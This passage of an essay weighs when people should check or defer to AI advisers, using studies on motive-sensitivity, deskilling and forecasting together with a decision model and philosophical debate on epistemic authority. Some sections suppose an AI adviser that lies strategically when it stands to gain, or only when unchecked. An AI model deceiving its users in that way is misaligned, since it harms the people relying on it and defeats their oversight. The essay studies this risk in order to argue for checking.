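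Their other proposals are more practical. Each AI agent would carry a secure credential listing its developer, version and main training data. Agents would also keep signed records of their sources. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine both records and publish its reasoning. "Knowledge sanctuaries", collections of human-vetted scientific and historical material, would give everyone a fixed point of reference.

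Such records would help with Goldman's problem. A reader could discover that twelve reports of a company's collapse all came from one piece of fiction, and count them as one. The records would be less useful when two systems had no contact but learned the same mistake in training. They could also expose people to surveillance, as Marchal and colleagues point out, because anyone who wants to track writers could use a record of who wrote what.

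### Using one AI to check another

An ordinary user could also have an AI check advice for him. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI could accompany a layperson to a meeting with a doctor or a financial broker to explain the jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. To do this well, the AI would have to discount what people say when they have a motive for saying it.

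In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones an image contained, then saw another player's figure. The models shifted their estimates further towards that figure if they had supposedly spied on the player's real answer than if the player had offered it as advice. People do this too, which makes sense because advice may be intended to mislead.

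In the second experiment, people ranging from strangers to loved ones recommended a product, property or treatment, and stood to earn different amounts from the recommendation. The researchers compared each model's reaction with that of an ideally rational listener who shared the model's opinions of the speaker's goodwill and incentives. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, it averaged 0.33 and was slightly negative when the model was advising a user, so the model was effectively ignoring who had made the recommendation and why.

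The third experiment used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. None of the three models reached a correlation of 0.2, and they did worse on longer segments. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, at best raising GPT-4o's correlation from about zero to 0.31. That is still weak, but these models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better. The experiment measured whether a model's opinion of the product was consistent with its opinion of the channel, not whether either opinion was correct.

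A user can use the extra sentence to tell his checker to consider what the adviser stands to gain. This should work better when the adviser is a broker, whose commission is easy to describe, than when it is another AI system, whose aims may be unknown.

The user also has to trust the checker. If a third AI checks the second, he then has to trust the third. The chain therefore has to end either in something he can judge for himself, such as a clause in a lease, or in a tool that many people have tested, such as a program that checks proofs.

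He can also test the checker directly. Suppose he takes 40 answers he knows to be right, puts mistakes into half of them and asks the checker to find the faulty ones. If it flags 18 of the 20 faulty answers and one of the sound ones, its false-acceptance rate is 10% and its true-acceptance rate is 95%. These rates apply to mistakes he could invent, and they may be much worse for the mistakes a stronger system makes, particularly if the checker would make the same ones.

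A different difficulty for institutions that use AI to check human experts is how the public reacts to seeing mistakes corrected. In an experiment reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid, and either the adviser or an AI then caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it.

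It was reasonable to think less of the adviser, and the AI's ratings may have stayed the same because it was never wrong. The result still suggests that a doctor whose AI visibly corrects her could lose patients to one who makes the same mistakes unnoticed, so professionals may prefer checks that the public cannot see.

### Whether anyone will still be able to check

Every arrangement so far relies on people who can recognise a mistake, and using AI may erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using an AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after it was introduced. Doctors found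 at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original rate. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection while in use, so this result suggests that something else changed. The study covered only about three months before and after the AI was introduced, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

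A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by assigning people at random. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The assistant had not made them significantly faster on average. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than people who let it write the code. The experiment was a single session with few participants, but the quiz covered reading code and finding errors, the abilities a person needs to supervise an AI that programs.

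The two studies concern different dangers. An experienced doctor who gets out of practice can presumably recover, while a trainee who relies on AI from the first day may never learn to check it. If so, the number of competent checkers could fall slowly for decades as older specialists retire. Marchal and colleagues note that loss of skill may take years to show up, and that AI changes so fast that a long study may be out of date by the time it ends.

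People have handed skills such as long division over to machines without much harm. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer, so its users lose little by being unable to catch one. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies because of how much thinking it lets people hand over, though it could also greatly improve people's understanding if developers and institutions used it well. AI may eventually be as reliable as a calculator on many subjects, but its honesty is less likely to become that dependable, because honesty need not improve with ability.

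Human experts could also keep their skills but lose their independence. If every reviewer consults the same few models, their reviews will share those models' mistakes. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts moved towards what language models would later predict, but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth. The study was too small to settle the matter, because it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its sample was also limited to skilled forecasters on a site that scores their accuracy, who are among the people least likely to copy an AI.

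Some professions already try to preserve skills that machines have made unnecessary on most days. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A hospital could do something similar by switching its AI off for a randomly chosen tenth of examinations. This would keep its doctors in practice and show the hospital how well they perform alone. But if the AI does find more adenomas, doctors would miss some in that tenth of examinations that they would have found with its help.

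## When deferring without checking is reasonable

Someone who checks the claims of a better-informed adviser will reject some that are true. If the gap in knowledge is large enough, they may do better to believe everything the adviser tells them. Similarly, a hospital that switched off its AI for a tenth of examinations to preserve its doctors' skills would miss some adenomas that the AI would have caught.

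### The argument for simply believing

The argument's premises are that the adviser is right more often than the listener and that the listener's corrections will add more mistakes than they remove. If both are true, a listener who wants to be right should accept the advice unchanged.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to machines in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, he held that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, since its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Bostrom said only that its beliefs would probably be more likely to be true "on most topics". He used the principle to suggest that we should not choose a superintelligence's values directly, but let it do some of the work of finding out what we truly want, because our moral views are probably flawed in ways we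 can't see.

A simple example supports the premise about corrections. Suppose again that the listener gets yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, the adviser gets them right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the listener always believes the adviser, he is wrong 2% of the time. If he sticks to his own answer in a random quarter of their disagreements, he is wrong 6.5% of the time. He is right in only about 8% of their disagreements, so overruling the adviser helps only if he can pick out the ones in which he is probably right.

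In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) goes further and argues that when you recognise someone as an authority, that person's belief should replace your own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption, and Zagzebski adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that he is in a hurry, but he doesn't weigh his hurry against the law. Zagzebski thinks you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that believing her is more likely than working it out yourself to give you the truth or a belief that survives your own reflection.

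Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* describes evidence that Zagzebski uses. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, which lowers their accuracy to about 62.5%. Someone who usually follows a good adviser but sometimes follows a hunch instead makes the same mistake if the hunches add no information.

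### When a filter beats blind trust

A listener's doubts usually contain some information, but they may not contain enough to make filtering an adviser's claims better than deferring. Suppose the adviser is right with probability r, and the listener accepts a share h of its true claims and a share f of its false ones. A true belief is worth 1 to him, a false belief is worth −L, and no belief is worth 0.

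If he believes everything, each claim is worth r − L(1 − r) to him on average. If he filters, each is worth rh − L(1 − r)f. By filtering he loses r(1 − h) in truths that he wrongly rejects, and saves L(1 − r)(1 − f) in falsehoods that he avoids. Filtering is therefore better than blind trust when

L(1 − r)(1 − f) > r(1 − h).

He could also believe nothing the adviser tells him, which is worth 0. This is the best policy once L is so high that even the claims that pass his filter are too risky to believe. The table shows both thresholds for a filter that accepts 80% of truths and 40% of falsehoods.

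| How often the adviser is right | Filtering beats believing everything when L is above | Believing nothing beats filtering when L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 8 |
| 90% | 3 | 18 |
| 95% | 6 | 38 |
| 99% | 33 | 198 |
| 99.9% | 333 | 1,998 |

If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a listener should filter its advice when a false belief would do more than about six times as much harm as a true one would do good. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the threshold is 33 times. Few people choosing a recipe or a film face harm that large relative to the benefit, but someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine might.

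A poor filter is seldom worth using. If a listener accepts 40% of truths and 35% of falsehoods from the 95% adviser, filtering is his best policy only when L is between about 18 and 22. He should believe everything when L is below that range and nothing when it is above. If a check rejects no truths and accepts no falsehoods, as is nearly the case with a formal proof checker, its only drawback is the effort of using it. If that effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.05 per claim and the adviser is right 99% of the time, the check is worthwhile whenever L is above 5.

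All of this assumes that the listener can suspend judgement. A patient whose adviser recommends an emergency operation cannot, because rejecting the advice means acting as though it were false. If wrongly following the advice would harm him as much as wrongly ignoring it, the size of L makes no difference, and filtering helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Out of 100 claims from the 95% adviser, the filter in the table would correct three mistakes and introduce 19, so this patient would do better to accept the advice than to trust his own doubts. High stakes favour checking when a listener can wait, or when wrongly following the advice would be worse than wrongly ignoring it.

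### When the adviser chooses its falsehoods

The inequality changes if the adviser is willing to lie. A listener who accepts 40% of an adviser's honest mistakes might accept 95% of the falsehoods it picks to deceive him. If he still accepts only 80% of truths, a claim he accepts is less likely to be true than one he has not examined, so filtering is never his best policy. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, he should believe everything it says if L is below 19 and nothing if L is above 19.

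A person deciding whether to defer also can't treat an adviser's reliability, r, as one fixed number, because it may be lower when the adviser has something to gain. Suppose 99% of an adviser's claims are true, and all the false ones are lies among the 5% where it has something to gain. It is right only 80% of the time on those claims, so trusting them blindly is worse than believing nothing if L, the harm from believing a false claim relative to the benefit from believing a true one, exceeds 4.

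The adviser's honesty may also depend on whether anyone checks its claims. Suppose listeners verify a random tenth of them with a test that catches every lie. An adviser that weighs gains against losses will then lie only if it would gain more from success than a ninth of what it would lose from exposure. If nobody checks, any gain is enough to make lying worthwhile. The inequality leaves out this benefit of checking because it treats r as fixed. A single chatbot user can ignore the benefit too, since his checks hardly affect how a company trains its models, but he then relies on other people to keep checking.

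The more competent an adviser is, the weaker the case for checking its advice. Doubts about its honesty restore that case, and high stakes often do too, but only for checks that the adviser cannot figure out and plan around.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks nobody should ever defer in the way Zagzebski recommends. Her first worry is about closed communities. A woman who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection, because the group has shaped how she reflects. By Zagzebski's standard, she could rationally believe those teachings.

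Preemption also seems to leave a listener unable to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. Lackey imagines a pastor who tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. She can recognize the claim as outrageous only by using what else she knows about men and women, which preemption requires her to set aside. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts the doctor's authority less than his own belief that this is too many pills, so the doctor stops being an authority for him. Lackey answers that this comparison is just a way of weighing evidence.

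In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption by pointing out that outrageous claims are sometimes true. Adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would let it sit 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people would expect almost no gap. A listener who rejected everything that seemed absurd would reject this, along with much of modern physics. Grundmann would let laypeople judge an expert's claims using only reasons from outside the expert's field. For example, a patient needs no medical knowledge to see that he can't swallow more than one pill a second. On medical matters, the expert has typically considered all the evidence the patient has, so the patient would count it twice by weighing it again.

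Lackey proposes better policies than following an authority every time, such as following her except when you are certain she is wrong. Whether this helps depends on how often you are certain but wrong. Suppose an adviser is right 99% of the time, and you are rightly certain that a tenth of its false claims are false. If you are also wrongly certain that one in a thousand of its true claims is false, this policy beats blind trust whenever L is above about 1. If you make that mistake with one true claim in fifty, L has to be above about 20. Most people don't know which error rate is closer to their own, particularly in a field they have never studied.

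On Lackey's own model, a listener should always weigh an expert's word with the rest of the evidence, as jurors weigh the testimony of experts for each side. A complete novice can still end up believing whatever the expert says, because the expert's reliability may be almost the only evidence he has. So the two models often lead to the same belief. They differ more if the listener later discovers that the adviser was unreliable. A listener who kept his own reasons can then return to them, while one who stopped collecting other evidence years ago has none to use. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel partly defends preemption, holding that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

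Lackey also thinks experts must be able to explain and defend what they say, even when it is true. In her example, Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on what a competent colleague has just told her. She hasn't seen the scans or heard the reasons for the diagnosis. The diagnosis is correct, and she may even know that it is, but she couldn't answer the patient's questions.

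She adds that a novice who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which explains things better or listens more carefully. Choosing on that basis may be sensible with hospital ethicists, but it is a poor way to choose an AI adviser. Chatbots can be clear, patient and attentive on subjects they get wrong, so a user might pick the most persuasive system instead of the most accurate.

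### Deferring to AI with exceptions

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies Lackey's side of the debate to machines. Lange accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, but argues that preemption is even riskier with them than with people. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has considered their reasons when it hasn't. AI may also have selected the sources they rely on, making it hard to notice a distortion those sources share. A doctor who replaces her reasoning with an AI's unexplained diagnosis loses her own grounds for belief without gaining new ones.

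Lange recommends deferring to such a system unless one of these exceptions applies:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider

The last exception is the most useful to an ordinary user, who often knows things about his own case that he hasn't told the system. If a patient remembers that he takes blood thinners, he can mention it and ask again. The other exceptions protect him less well from a much smarter adviser. Leading AI systems share many of their errors, so they may agree on a wrong answer. A system that lied only when it was safe might also show no bias or recurring errors.

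Although Lange presents this rule as an alternative to preemption, a user who follows it will accept most answers outright, much as Zagzebski would advise. That also weakens Lange's claim that the rule keeps human experts in practice, since a radiologist who needs to question only two scans in a hundred will get little practice.

Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference. Some medical imaging tools come close, because they do one job, have passed rigorous clinical trials and let doctors question odd results. A general chatbot has no such boundaries. Lange also finds AI advice attractive because it is free from social and economic pressure, but this is truer of a hospital's scan reader than of a chatbot whose developer needs subscribers. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), cited by Alnasser and colleagues, gives some support to Lange's caution. People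 who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. But that result can't settle how people should treat an adviser far better than they are.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

The case for deferring to an AI system as one would to an expert often rests on an analogy. Laypeople reasonably accept the judgements of specialists whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and *AI and the expert* suggests that our relation to some opaque AI systems may be similar. Some philosophers object that such deference to AI makes no sense. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes the analogy, arguing that the opacity experts and AI systems share to some degree does not show that they deserve the same blind trust.

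Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They also doubt that people must call AI either a scientific instrument or an expert, since it may be a new case that fits both descriptions.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that real expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that they do not display. In their view, a person who uses an AI system skilfully can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a summary from the Zurich bioethics institute IBME, adds that AI alone can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts". The claim about abilities is harder to defend now that AI systems have solved famous open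 problems in mathematics, though this doesn't show that they understand their solutions.

A listener who wants only true beliefs may not need to know whether the adviser understands anything. The filtering inequality doesn't depend on it, and people already rely on calculators, which understand nothing. *Of Opaque Oracles* similarly argues that scientists can rely on opaque AI systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, without the kind of trust they place in colleagues, provided that the systems' reliability is well established. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also ties trust in tools to their design and calibration, and warns that people instead treat an AI's text, including its explanations of its own answers, as an authority.

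An adviser's understanding does matter when a listener has to guess how well it will handle a new kind of question. An engineer who understands why bridges stand up will probably notice when a design is unlike any she has seen, while a system that has only matched patterns may not. Willingness to help matters too. The philosopher Christoph Jäger, whose definition Lange adopts, counts someone as an authority for you only if they are able and prepared to help you reach your epistemic goals. By that definition, users can't tell whether even a very knowledgeable system is an authority unless they can tell whether it is honest.

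### Moral questions

Bostrom proposed deference partly as a way to choose values, which is where many philosophers think it is least appropriate. Lackey quotes Bernard Williams, who held that there are no ethical experts. If there were, a student who understood a professor's moral conclusion but not the reasoning might have some reason to accept it on the professor's authority, and Williams presumed that nobody believed this. Yet people at least behave as if they believe it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice on a dilemma influenced people whether or not it gave an argument.

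Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey also discusses, argues that even if moral experts exist, they are hard to identify. Experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent and fairly uncontroversial way to check who is right, and morality has none. A system might be right about 99% of moral questions, but nobody could confirm this the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction, so a listener has no figure for r. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes a related warning from Klincewicz and Frank that an AI which treats morality as a set of facts to detect may mistake bias for moral fact. If morality instead depends on human attitudes, people already have some of the evidence, and the system's advantage may be smaller.

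Zagzebski is more hopeful. She thinks reflective people can recognise wisdom even in people from the distant past, such as Socrates, the Buddha and Jesus. But their followers could judge them partly by how they lived, and an AI system has no comparable life to examine.

The case for moral deference is strongest for people who have reason to distrust their own judgement. Paulina Sliwa points out that someone whose judgement is biased can't count on more reflection to correct it, because the reflection may be biased too. A manager who wants to promote her friend will probably keep finding reasons to do it. She can stop searching for reasons by taking advice. An AI system could provide that advice, as long as it doesn't work out which answer she hopes for and give her that.

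People can also defer on part of a moral question. A woman deciding whether her father should move into a care home might accept an AI's estimate of his risk of falling, but still decide for herself how much his wish to stay at home should count. According to Lackey, hospital ethics consultants work in roughly this way. They help doctors and families think through the options, and seldom tell them what to do. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce argue in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* that both authority on moral questions and skill at acting well can count as moral expertise. An AI system could have moral knowledge without being skilled at acting well.

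### Understanding for oneself

A listener may want to understand an answer as well as have it, even when the adviser is reliable and honest. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger argues that preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's belief, has problematic results. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it. If she replaced her reasons with the professor's belief, she would no longer believe the theorem because of her proof, but only because the professor believes it.

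This is a good objection to discarding reasons, but not to believing the adviser. Once computers had checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians could accept it before they understood it, and some are still working through it. A patient can likewise accept a diagnosis and read about the disease later. But people who already have an answer may never ask why it is right.

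Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that people who let AI make their decisions could lose practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a specific situation, even if every decision improved. Following Aristotle, they think people acquire this ability only through practice and value having it for its own sake. Critics reply that preserving one's own practical wisdom is a selfish reason to keep making bad decisions when other people suffer the consequences. For example, a judge's need for practice hardly justifies sentencing people more unfairly than a machine would.

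A homeowner can reasonably accept an AI's advice about his boiler without understanding it, but a judge who did the same with a sentence couldn't explain to the defendant why he was going to prison. She could reach her own view before consulting the system. That takes longer, and it will make little difference to the sentences if she nearly always adopts the system's answer, but it keeps her in practice, which matters because she has to answer the defendant's questions.
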